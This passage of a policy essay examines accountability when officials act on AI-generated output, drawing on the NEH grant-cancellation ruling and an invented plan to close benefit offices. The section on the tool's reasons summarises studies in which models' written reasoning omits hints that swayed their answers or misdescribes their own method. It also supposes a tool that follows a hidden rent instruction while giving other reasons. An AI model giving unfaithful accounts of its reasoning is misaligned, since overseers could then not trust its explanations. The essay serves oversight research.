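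By the same reasoning, the benefits agency can't use the excuse that "the tool proposed it" either. The reasoning doesn't settle who inside the agency made the choice, which could be the minister, a programme manager or whoever told the tool to keep rent low.

#### What the evidence changed

In July 2025, McMahon ordered the government to suspend the cancellations while the case continued, because the First Amendment claim looked strong. But at that point she thought the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked the power to make the cancellations. The evidence before her included no detailed account of DOGE's role and nothing about its use of ChatGPT, and the notices carried the name of the agency's acting head.

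The government later produced 27 documents, all from the NEH, and presented them as the administrative record, the material the deciding officials had acted on. None contained the criteria for choosing grants, identified who had applied those criteria, or mentioned AI. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to complete it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. She later found that it had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not searched for the rest in good faith.

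The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath. Under the 1941 *Morgan* ruling, an agency head doesn't normally have to explain how he reached a decision. In this case the parties disagreed about whether the agency head had made a decision at all, and 27 documents with no account of the selection couldn't settle the question. The scholarly associations used the new evidence to ask for judgment on 6 March 2026, as ACLS announced, and won without a trial about two months later.

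The plaintiffs were lucky that people had put so much in writing. If McDonald had telephoned Fox instead of emailing, the most damaging sentence in the case might not exist. The plaintiffs would still have had Cavanaugh's testimony that he and Fox overruled McDonald, and messages in which NEH staff told recipients that DOGE had cancelled their awards. One manager wrote that "this was not an agency decision". But an official who quietly gives in to pressure seldom leaves such clear evidence, and without it the presumption of regularity would favour the government.

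#### Limits and appeals

One trial judge made this ruling, and other courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. It doesn't ban AI. McMahon objected to Fox's keyword searches for much the same reasons as she objected to his use of ChatGPT, and a chairperson could presumably use ChatGPT to find recipients with overdue financial reports, check the results and act on them. She didn't decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act, so the case doesn't settle whether a 20-word answer from a language model, applied to a lawful criterion, is an adequate basis for a government decision.

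Parts of the ruling could be vulnerable on appeal. A judge may skip the trial only if no important fact is in genuine dispute, and McDonald had sworn that he made the decision. McMahon decided that his testimony was too heavily contradicted to count, which seems right given his email, but a higher court might want a trial on the point. The Supreme Court said in 2025 that claims like this one, that the government lacked the power to act, are strictly limited when no statute provides for them. The government also argued that disputes over grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order an agency to reverse a decision.

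WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported on the evening of the ruling that it was not clear whether the government planned to appeal. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that the plaintiffs had already filed their own appeal on 1 August 2025, after McMahon dismissed some of their claims, and that the appeals court refused in September to speed it up. That appeal concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes, and ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* confirms that the plaintiffs were still pursuing it after the May ruling.

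The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the government must withdraw the notices but doesn't have to pay the grants immediately. More than a year had passed, and some recipients had taken unpaid leave or turned down other work because their grants required it.

McDonald looked at some of the grants and objected but couldn't change the result, whereas the benefits agency's minister could change any date in the schedule but didn't look. A court that followed McMahon wouldn't necessarily find that the minister had lost control of the decision, since nobody overruled him. A claimant who argued instead that he had ignored a relevant matter would have to overcome the presumption of regularity.

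### Where the blame lands

The notices gave McDonald's email address for "only urgent questions", so an angry recipient would have written to him. Even after the ruling, WTOP News reported that McDonald "sent letters" cancelling the grants, in an article that also described DOGE's lack of authority. The Spokesman-Review reported instead that DOGE had placed his signature on the letters.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how people blame a human for what an automated system did, even when that human had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but a moral crumple zone, she argues, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

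One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed. Much of the blame fell on them, although the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

McDonald only partly fits Elish's idea. He lacked control because two people took it from him, and ChatGPT was one of their tools. But he could have refused to let them use his name, a choice McMahon called his "one and only decision". Even if refusing hadn't saved any grants, the recipients, and eventually the court, would have known who was cancelling them. Elish's idea helps explain why blame reached him first, but it doesn't excuse his decision to let them use his name.

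The minister fits even less well, since he had both the legal power and the staff to change the schedule. A junior official would be a better example. Suppose the minister authorises her to sign the 40 formal decisions on a Friday afternoon, when the leases are already ending and the removal vans are booked. She could formally refuse, but that would stop a national programme. If the closures go badly, her name is on the decisions. Counsel could be in a similar position if ministers treat a legal review as approval of the whole plan.

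### Saying what the signatory did

One remedy is to attach a short statement of what the signatory read and changed. The benefits minister might write that he read the ten-page summary and the 40 formal decisions, didn't read the other 560 steps, compared two orders of closure, and moved the coastal closure from month 9 to month 11. Anyone who later questioned him would know what to ask. The statement would also protect him from the claim that he had personally approved a removal date in step 417.

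Government lawyers would have good reason to advise against disclosing how much a minister read before signing. At present a bare signature comes with a presumption that the minister did his job, and an honest statement that he read ten pages could destroy that presumption. Agencies are therefore unlikely to volunteer such statements, so a legislature or a central office would have to require them. Gottlieb's ratification is a small counterexample, because his account of reviewing the rule helped the FDA's case, though he had a creditable review to report.

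Officials might also exaggerate. A minister who reads ten pages may sign a statement that he reviewed the plan "in full", since nobody watched him do it. Asking for specifics, such as one alternative he rejected and why, would make this harder because they are difficult to give without having examined the plan. The number of changes he made is a poorer guide, because a sound draft may need none and an official worried about seeming careless can change a few dates unnecessarily.

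The statement would help most in cases like McDonald's. An honest one would have recorded that he read parts of a spreadsheet, advised DOGE to spare some grants and changed nothing. The plaintiffs needed months of litigation to establish roughly the same facts. But the people who typed his signature could also have typed a statement, so signatories would have to enter it through an account that only they can use.

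#### Separate signatures

The agency could also require two kinds of signature. One official would sign to adopt the tool for this job, including its instructions, its data and the goals it should favour. Whoever holds the relevant power would then sign each legal decision that uses the tool's output.

If the NEH had required a signature for adopting the tool, someone would have had to show McDonald the prompt. He would have learned that DOGE was using ChatGPT, which he thought unsuitable, and might have asked what "DEI" meant. At the benefits agency, the same requirement would reveal the instruction to keep rent low. It adds little work, because officials need to sign only once for each plan, and it exposes choices that no reviewer could see in the finished schedule.

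Signing each legal decision takes more time. At five minutes a grant, McDonald would have needed about 123 hours for 1,477 cancellations, or 15 eight-hour days. That is every working day between his first meeting with Fox and Cavanaugh and the first notices. DOGE would have called this obstruction, although the NEH usually considered every grant individually. At 15 minutes each, the benefits agency's 40 decisions would take ten hours, which is reasonable for moving services that 200,000 people use.

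But 40 separate signatures could be 40 quick approvals, none of which would cover the gap between the coastal lease and the new centre. Somebody has to sign for the order of closures as a whole, even though no statute treats that order as a decision. The overseer whom Thompson would name in advance is the natural choice.

More signatures also mean more people to blame, and if Elish is right, some of them will have little control. The agency could reduce that risk by asking for each signature before it gives notice on the lease, while a refusal can still change something. It should also ensure that a refusal stops the step. SweetREX's sign-off columns met neither condition, since the software ignored them. At the NEH, a refusal would have had to stop two men sending the notices from accounts the agency didn't control.

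## Why reviewers miss the tool's errors

A minister who reads every line of a schedule before signing it may still miss its faults, and the power to refuse it only helps if the minister notices them.

People who work with automated advice tend to accept it without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she accepts something wrong from the tool, such as a re-registration deadline shorter than the law allows. She makes an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because the tool hasn't flagged it, such as a plan's lack of home visits.

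Omissions from a schedule are probably more dangerous than wrong steps. A wrong step has a date and a responsible body, so somebody eventually has to carry it out and may object. If the builders can't finish the regional centre by month 11, for example, they will probably say so before then. Nobody is assigned a missing step or given a deadline for it, so the first person to notice may be a claimant waiting at home. To catch it earlier, a reviewer has to know from another source what the plan should contain.

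The two months without a counter on the coast are also, in effect, an omission, because no line of the schedule mentions the gap.

### The cockpit experiments

The distinction comes from research on flying. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked with Kathleen Mosier and NASA to study how people use automated aids. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into a red zone. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the monitor sometimes made mistakes but that the map and gauges never did.

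The monitor handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, gave no alert for six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without an alert (41%), compared with 0.18 of the same six (3%) for students who had never had a monitor. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), although the correct reading was on their screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

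On average, the students thought the monitor was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in it doesn't explain their errors. But those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Students with the monitor still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the group without it. An agency could therefore be right to keep a tool that makes its reviewers less alert, if the errors it prevents matter more than those it causes. Average accuracy isn't enough to judge this, because one missed error may mean a late letter and another a closed office.

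The 41% figure doesn't carry over to a government plan. The students had ten seconds to react to a gauge while steering, and counsel may have days. But the gauges showed the students every problem, whereas the schedule doesn't mention the home visits. People probably check less carefully when an aid raises no alarm, but how much less will depend on the work.

### Following a tool without trusting it

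From 2014, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups using 24 pieces of data, such as age, disability and time out of work. The group determined what help a person could apply for, and job centres had little to offer the third group, about 30% of the total. Clerks could refuse any result, but they overrode just under one in 100, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

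The clerks' reasons for the 1% were mostly more practical than automation bias. They lacked time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, notes that the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so many clerks must have been accepting results from a tool they had a low opinion of.

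The 1% may understate how often clerks intervened. When a jobseeker named the main obstacle to finding work, the clerk had to match the answer to one of 22 options. A clerk who disliked the likely result could presumably have picked another option, and the statistics would then have shown agreement. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have decided what data the system could use.

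An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool is wrong. If 30 of the benefits agency's 600 steps contain errors, a perfect reviewer will change those 30 steps, for an override rate of 5%. A reviewer who changes 30 sound steps and misses all 30 errors will have the same rate.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The researchers had already measured the applicants' performance, so they could tell good AI advice from bad. They paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

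About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, but those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Neither AI influenced their choices much, though. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, although its advice may have been unusually accurate because the researchers didn't test the models on a separate group of applicants.

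Because the professionals ignored much of the tool's advice, Gaudeul and colleagues report algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet the professionals' decisions still reflected some of the tool's prejudice, which suggests that a sceptical reviewer is not necessarily a safe one. In its summary of the study, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

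Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whose experiments Gaudeul and colleagues cite, tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested Dutch civil servants, they again found no general automation bias, but the effect of stereotypes didn't reappear. The Dutch benefits scandal may have made officials wary of such advice.

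These results are only mildly reassuring. They suggest that people don't give algorithms special deference, but people may also defer too much to human experts. Counsel might also have missed the coastal gap if an experienced planner had written the schedule, but they could at least have phoned the planner to ask why the coast came first.

#### Language models and long documents

Reviewers may also get into the habit of relying on a chatbot. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions for a task, a direct answer, or both. In a later essay, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he writes that direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious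 errors. The essay gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. If he is right, a planning tool, which also gives finished answers, becomes riskier as its record improves, because counsel who have read several sound schedules will probably skim the next one.

No official or lawyer reviewed a long plan in any of these experiments. Most involved separate cases, each with its own answer, and a clerk who handles hundreds of cases can gradually learn where the tool goes wrong. But a minister may see one national schedule in his career, and he learns about the coastal gap only in month 9. *Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment closer to document review. Its 2,784 participants saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and either accepted or flagged the values that an AI had extracted. They had the right answer in front of them, as a reviewer does when she checks a notice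 period against a statute. She has no such reference for home visits that a plan leaves out.

Evidence about attention probably applies better to government plans. Green (2021) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that, in experiments on simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and lay people to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. A schedule with columns for dates, costs and responsible bodies will similarly encourage reviewers to think more about those things and less about matters without a column, such as claimants who can't travel.

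### Thirty wrong steps

Suppose that 30 of the 600 steps are wrong. Ten contain legal errors, such as too short a notice period, and 20 contain practical ones, such as an opening date that the builders can't meet. Counsel find eight of the legal errors and two of the practical ones. They have done their own job well, but 20 errors remain, 18 of them practical.

The agency then asks a second person to read the corrected schedule. How much that helps depends on who she is and how she reads:

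| Second reviewer | Old errors she finds | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks independently and finds half | 10 | 10 |
| Defers to counsel and finds a tenth | 2 | 18 |
| Another lawyer, as good as counsel at each kind of error | 3 to 4 | About 17 |
| An operations manager who finds 80% of practical errors and 10% of legal ones | 14 to 15 | About 5 |
| Finds half but also spoils 2% of the sound steps | 10 | About 22 |

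Deference accounts for the entire difference between the first two rows. In the second row, the reviewer assumes that counsel have already dealt with anything serious, so eight more errors remain in the plan.

Skitka tested whether a second person helps in another simulated flight experiment, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of omission and commission as the students who worked alone, possibly because people make less effort when they share a task. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, much as a senior official reviewing a plan has other work.

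The third and fourth rows suggest that an agency should choose a second reviewer who knows different things from the first. Another lawyer would spend most of her time looking for legal errors, and few of those remain. Even 17 is optimistic, because a lawyer with the same training would probably miss the two legal errors that counsel missed. An operations manager may have less authority than a second lawyer, but she knows how long it takes to fit out an office.

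The last row shows how an overeager reviewer can make the schedule worse. After counsel's corrections, 580 steps are sound. If the reviewer changes 2% of them for the worse, she adds about 12 errors while removing ten, though her many changes might look like diligence.

None of this arithmetic covers missing steps, so a reviewer could correct all 30 errors and the home visits would still stop.

### Can a reviewer make a bad tool look safe?

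Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 laws or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require an official to keep discretion over the result, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. He argues that an agency can avoid the first kind of rule by giving a person a nominal role, and that the other two assume abilities most people lack. Police officers in London, for example, believed matches from a live facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were correct.

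Green also argues that requiring human review can do harm. The requirement reassures lawmakers and the public that a faulty tool is safe to allow because someone will catch its mistakes. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the officials who operate it, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that may only support sentences judges would have reached anyway.

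The contradiction is weaker for a planning tool, because the tool saves weeks of drafting even if an official would have chosen the same order of closures. But she can't know whether she would have chosen that order until she has thought about it, so the agency can't skip that thinking and keep the justification.

#### When people overrule good advice

People also overrule good advice and make results worse, which is a reason not to conclude from Green's argument that reviewers should simply disagree more. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate. Most of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lost money by departing from the advice they were given.

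Green accepts this evidence and adds that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, which has inflated detention rates. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. He therefore criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with a tool as a sign that nobody is really deciding. Such guidance may encourage overrides whether or not they improve decisions.

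The disagreement is about what follows. Someone impressed by the tools' accuracy might conclude that officials should get out of the way. Green replies that if a tool needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. I would put more weight on whether a question has a measurable answer, which varies within a single schedule. <br>

Whether builders can finish by month 11 has a right answer, so an official who overrules a good forecast on a hunch will probably do damage. But there is no right answer to whether the coast should move before the hills, so a minister who reverses the tool's order is making a political choice that the tool had no authority to make, rather than overruling good advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act (2025)* raises a similar difficulty in European law. Overseers under the act must protect fundamental rights as well as watch for inaccuracy. Where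 people disagree about what is fair, it is hard to prove that automation bias distorted an overseer's judgement, and expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to do so for now.

Green may also be slightly too pessimistic about reviewers. He cites an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Some reviewers can evidently catch errors under some conditions, so an agency should find out whether its own reviewers can.

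He proposes something close to that. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't start without approval. The benefits agency could gather its evidence by taking the original plan for an earlier reorganisation, whose failures it already knows, and counting how many of them officials who weren't involved can find. One approval wouldn't be enough, though, because the next plan may come with a new instruction about rent.

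### What might help

Training helps with one kind of error, following wrong instructions. In her experiment with pairs, Skitka told some students that they could verify the monitor's instructions and others that they must. She told a third group about both kinds of automation error and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better, with about a third fewer errors than the first. No form of training reduced omissions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, so printing "AI-generated, check carefully" at the top of a schedule may not help either.

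To find omissions, counsel and programme staff could list what any acceptable plan must contain before they see the tool's draft, then compare the draft with the list. Writing all 600 steps first would lose the benefit of the tool, but they could write the list in an afternoon. A good list would include "every area has an open counter in every month" and "home visits continue". The case for this rests mainly on common sense. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, all the professionals stated their preferences before choosing, and the AI still influenced them. However, they had only rated characteristics such as income and education in general, so the experiment didn't test whether judging a particular case first would protect them.

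Planted errors measure a reviewer's attention better than they improve it. The cockpit researchers used them throughout, and Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still detect a system's failures after long use. Suppose the agency hides ten errors in a copy of the schedule, and a reviewer finds three of them along with nine genuine ones. If the genuine errors are equally hard to find, she catches about 30% of them, so the schedule originally had about 30 and about 21 remain. With only ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The agency could also test directly whether reviewers notice omissions by deleting a necessary step and seeing who asks for it. It would need to make sure the minister doesn't sign the altered copy.

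Requiring as much work to accept a result as to reject it would remove the incentive in SweetREX's form, where agreeing was quicker. The Polish case supports this indirectly, since clerks there had practical reasons to accept results they may have doubted. But equal effort won't make a tired official examine the results more closely. If she has to write three sentences either way, she may paste the same three into every row. Protecting her from a supervisor's displeasure might do more. The Polish clerks feared repercussions, which suggests that agencies should treat that fear as a separate problem.

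The evidence for lighter caseloads is somewhat better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and lack of time was the Polish clerks' main difficulty. Reading the benefits agency's schedule at five minutes a step would take 50 hours, which is reasonable for a plan that affects 200,000 people. But a reviewer who spent those hours checking one line at a time could still miss conflicts between steps. Sorting the steps by place would probably help, because she would read everything about the coastal office and its replacement together. Each of the 30 offices would have about 20 steps, few enough that the gap between month 9 and month 11 would be hard to miss.

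Explanations of a tool's output are a popular remedy, but they have a poor record. Green reports studies in which they failed to help people use predictions well, and some in which they increased trust in wrong recommendations. In one experiment, people's trust grew even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Spatola describes a more hopeful analysis from Stanford University, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them was easier than doing the task and people had a reason to check.

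If a language model wrote a paragraph explaining why the coast comes first, it would fail the first condition, because an official would have to examine the other possible orders to verify it. A monthly list of every area without an open counter would easily meet the condition, because the official would only have to look for entries that shouldn't be there. An ordinary program could produce that list from the dates in the schedule, without AI.

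Agencies could also tell reviewers that they will have to answer for their work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a finding that such accountability reduces automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed it on airline pilots in simulated flights, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, so the result doesn't prove that an agency can create the feeling by putting an official's name on a plan.

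The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A minister who signs a statement about what he checked could therefore be wrong without lying, especially if he writes it from memory after a parliamentary committee has started asking about the coast.

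## What must be recorded and who audits it

A minister can misremember what he checked, so his agency needs to record who did what as the work happens. An audit trail is a set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct how an agency reached a decision and who made it. Software companies often use the term more narrowly, for a program's log of its own activity. Such a log might show the exact second at which the planning tool put the coastal closure in month 9, but a claimant who has lost her office will want to know who decided to close it and how they reached that decision.

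Those questions are a good guide to what the record should contain. A parliamentary committee would probably start with who set the goal and who told the tool to keep rent low. It would ask which version of the model the agency used, what instructions and data it was given, and what it produced. Then it would ask what each person changed and why, who approved the result, and which law gave them the power. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* covers the technical questions fairly well, since its list of AI records includes prompts, parameters, source datasets and outputs. To answer the questions about people, an agency also needs records that no AI system generates by itself.

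Here is a complete entry for one step of the invented schedule, in a version of the story where somebody notices the gap:

| Question | Entry for step 212, "Close the coastal office" |
| --- | --- |
| Who set the goal? | Minister, 8 January: move everyone to 12 regional centres within 24 months. Head of property, 15 January: keep rent low |
| Which model? | Planning tool 3.1, running the supplier's model of 2 February, with all settings saved |
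| Which instructions and data? | Instruction file 7, in full; lease register of 1 February; last year's visitor numbers. No data on home visits |
| What came out? | "Close in month 9, when the lease ends." First draft saved unedited |
| Who changed it, and why? | Operations manager, 3 March: moved to month 11, when the regional centre opens. Otherwise 6,700 people have no counter for two months. Extra rent: $40,000 |
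| What did she reject? | Opening the centre early, because the builders could not finish |
| Who checked it? | Counsel, 10 March: power to close the office and duty to consult. Did not check dates or the order of closures |
| Who approved it, and under which power? | Minister, 20 March, under the statute on closing benefit offices. Read this entry and compared two orders of closure |

Six hundred entries like this would run to about 100,000 words, and nobody would read them. The agency could record the goal, model, instructions and data once for the whole plan, then require written reasons for the 40 formal decisions, any step an official changed, and the order of closures as a whole. The most useful words in the entry may be "no data on home visits", because a reader can learn from them what the tool could not have taken into account.

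SweetREX's spreadsheet recorded much less about its reviewers. According to the guide in HUD's papers, people commenting on the same row were to use different font colours, so copying the comments into a plain text file would remove the record of who wrote what. A court will want the agency's reasons, but the "evidence-backed flags" that DOGE promised on one of its slides would "protect you in court" contain the tool's reasons instead.

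### Detecting later changes

If the coastal closure goes badly and someone edits the record to make it look as if the operations manager approved month 9, chained cryptographic fingerprints can reveal the edit.

A hash function turns any file into a short code, its fingerprint. The same file always produces the same code, a change of one character produces a completely different one, and for modern functions nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. To build a chain, the software combines each new entry with the previous fingerprint before it calculates the next:

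- F1 = hash of entry 1
- F2 = hash of entry 2 and F1
- F3 = hash of entry 3 and F2

If someone alters entry 2, it no longer matches F2. If they also replace F2, F3 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the chain.

An insider who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint in seconds, so the agency has to deposit the latest fingerprint with someone else. Haber and Stornetta described linked fingerprints in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), and the company they founded began printing one every week in the *New York Times* in 1995. The benefits agency could send its latest fingerprint to the national audit office every Friday. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the plan, so even a confidential schedule is safe to include in the log.

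A mismatch shows that someone changed the record, but it doesn't restore the original text, so the auditor still needs a copy. If someone edits Wednesday's entry on Thursday, before the weekly deposit, there will be no mismatch.

The larger weakness is that a chain protects false entries as well as true ones. It can't show whether the operations manager made the change entered under her name, or whether the head of property gave his instruction about rent by telephone. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, a perfect chain would have preserved McDonald's typed signature on notices he didn't write.

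### Running the tool again

An auditor who tries to check the record by giving the same language model the same instructions will often get a different schedule, because the model writes one fragment of text at a time and normally chooses each at random from several likely candidates. The Department of the Interior (2026) policy on generative AI warns staff that the same input may yield different outputs. It adds that settings can reduce the variation in some tools, but that more consistent output isn't necessarily more reliable.

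An AI model can give different answers to the same request even with its randomness turned off. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a model the same request 1,000 times, with settings that made it always choose the most likely next fragment of text. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 fragments, then 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

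The cause was rounding. Computers round after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A busy server handles requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order of the sums. When two candidates are almost tied, a tiny difference determines which is chosen, and everything afterwards depends on that choice. In a schedule, a tiny difference in a near tie between the coast and the hills could rearrange hundreds of later steps.

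He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer affected the answers, and all 1,000 came out the same. In their speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. An agency that runs its own model could accept the slower speed, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on the supplier to make the fix. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the supplier may also update or withdraw the model, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

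The agency has to save the original output because rerunning the tool may not reproduce it. Reruns can still help show whether the order was arbitrary. If the coast comes first in 19 schedules out of 20, something in the instructions or data is probably driving the result. If it comes first in only 11, the choice was close to arbitrary, and the minister should know that before anyone cites the tool's order as a reason to put the coast first.

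### The tool's reasons and the officials' reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text doesn't always include what influenced the answer, so the agency can't rely on it as the recorded explanation of the plan.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so detail isn't evidence that an explanation is honest.

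Explanations that a model gives afterwards can also be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced a smaller model's internal calculations as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method taught in schools, of carrying the 1.

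These findings partly reflect how easy the tasks were. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that models almost always revealed a hint when it was too complicated to use without reasoning in writing. All three studies also used models that companies have since replaced. But an instruction to keep rent low is a simple hint, so a tool could easily follow it and then justify the closure date by citing lease management and efficient sequencing.

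The record should keep the tool's reasons, clearly labelled as its output, separate from the officials' own reasons. Officials, like AI tools, can invent reasons after the event. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. But an official can be questioned about her reasons and may face consequences if they are false. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts have also judged an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, so if the file contains only the tool's explanation, the agency's lawyers can't replace it later with a better one.

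### What agencies must keep

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run. The system's supplier and the body that uses it must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. These duties would probably apply to sorting the coastal claimants, but not to the schedule of closures.

If the agency sorted the claimants at the start of such a plan, the six-month minimum for keeping logs would run out three months before their office closed. A claimant could argue that a suitable period has to last until the visits begin, and other laws may require longer. The logs also needn't contain an official's reasons for accepting the system's results, because they are meant to help people spot risks and monitor how the system works.

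The US Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their policies and decisions adequately. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an output counts depends on what the agency does with it, for example whether the agency relies on it in a decision, circulates it or stores it in an agency system. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the guidance memo to 21 August.

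In one of the memo's examples, an employee asks an AI system some early questions for a white paper, then changes her topic and never uses or shares the answers. Her chat is probably not a record, even if she turned on the feature that saves it. That seems sensible, since there is little need to keep abandoned ideas. Government Executive reported that uses of commercial programs such as ChatGPT were also unlikely to be records, but the memo excludes only the software. If an official saves an answer from ChatGPT in an agency system and acts on it, that answer would probably be a record.

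Two other parts of the memo could leave gaps in an audit trail. Under the memo, material that stays on a company's platform, such as ChatGPT or Claude, has "not necessarily" been received by the agency. The agency may also destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, once the later record exists. An agency could try to treat the instruction to keep rent low as intermediary and delete it on the day the schedule was finished. That would be hard to reconcile with the memo's requirement that agencies' policies make proper scrutiny by Congress possible and document how basic policies were formed, but an objection raised after the deletion would come too late to preserve the file.

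Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they create no records of their AI use. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, observes that the blunt exchanges with ChatGPT in the humanities grants case made the government's discriminatory motive clear, and that such evidence is extremely rare. Officials therefore have a motive to avoid creating these records, and may prefer AI systems that don't save what they type.

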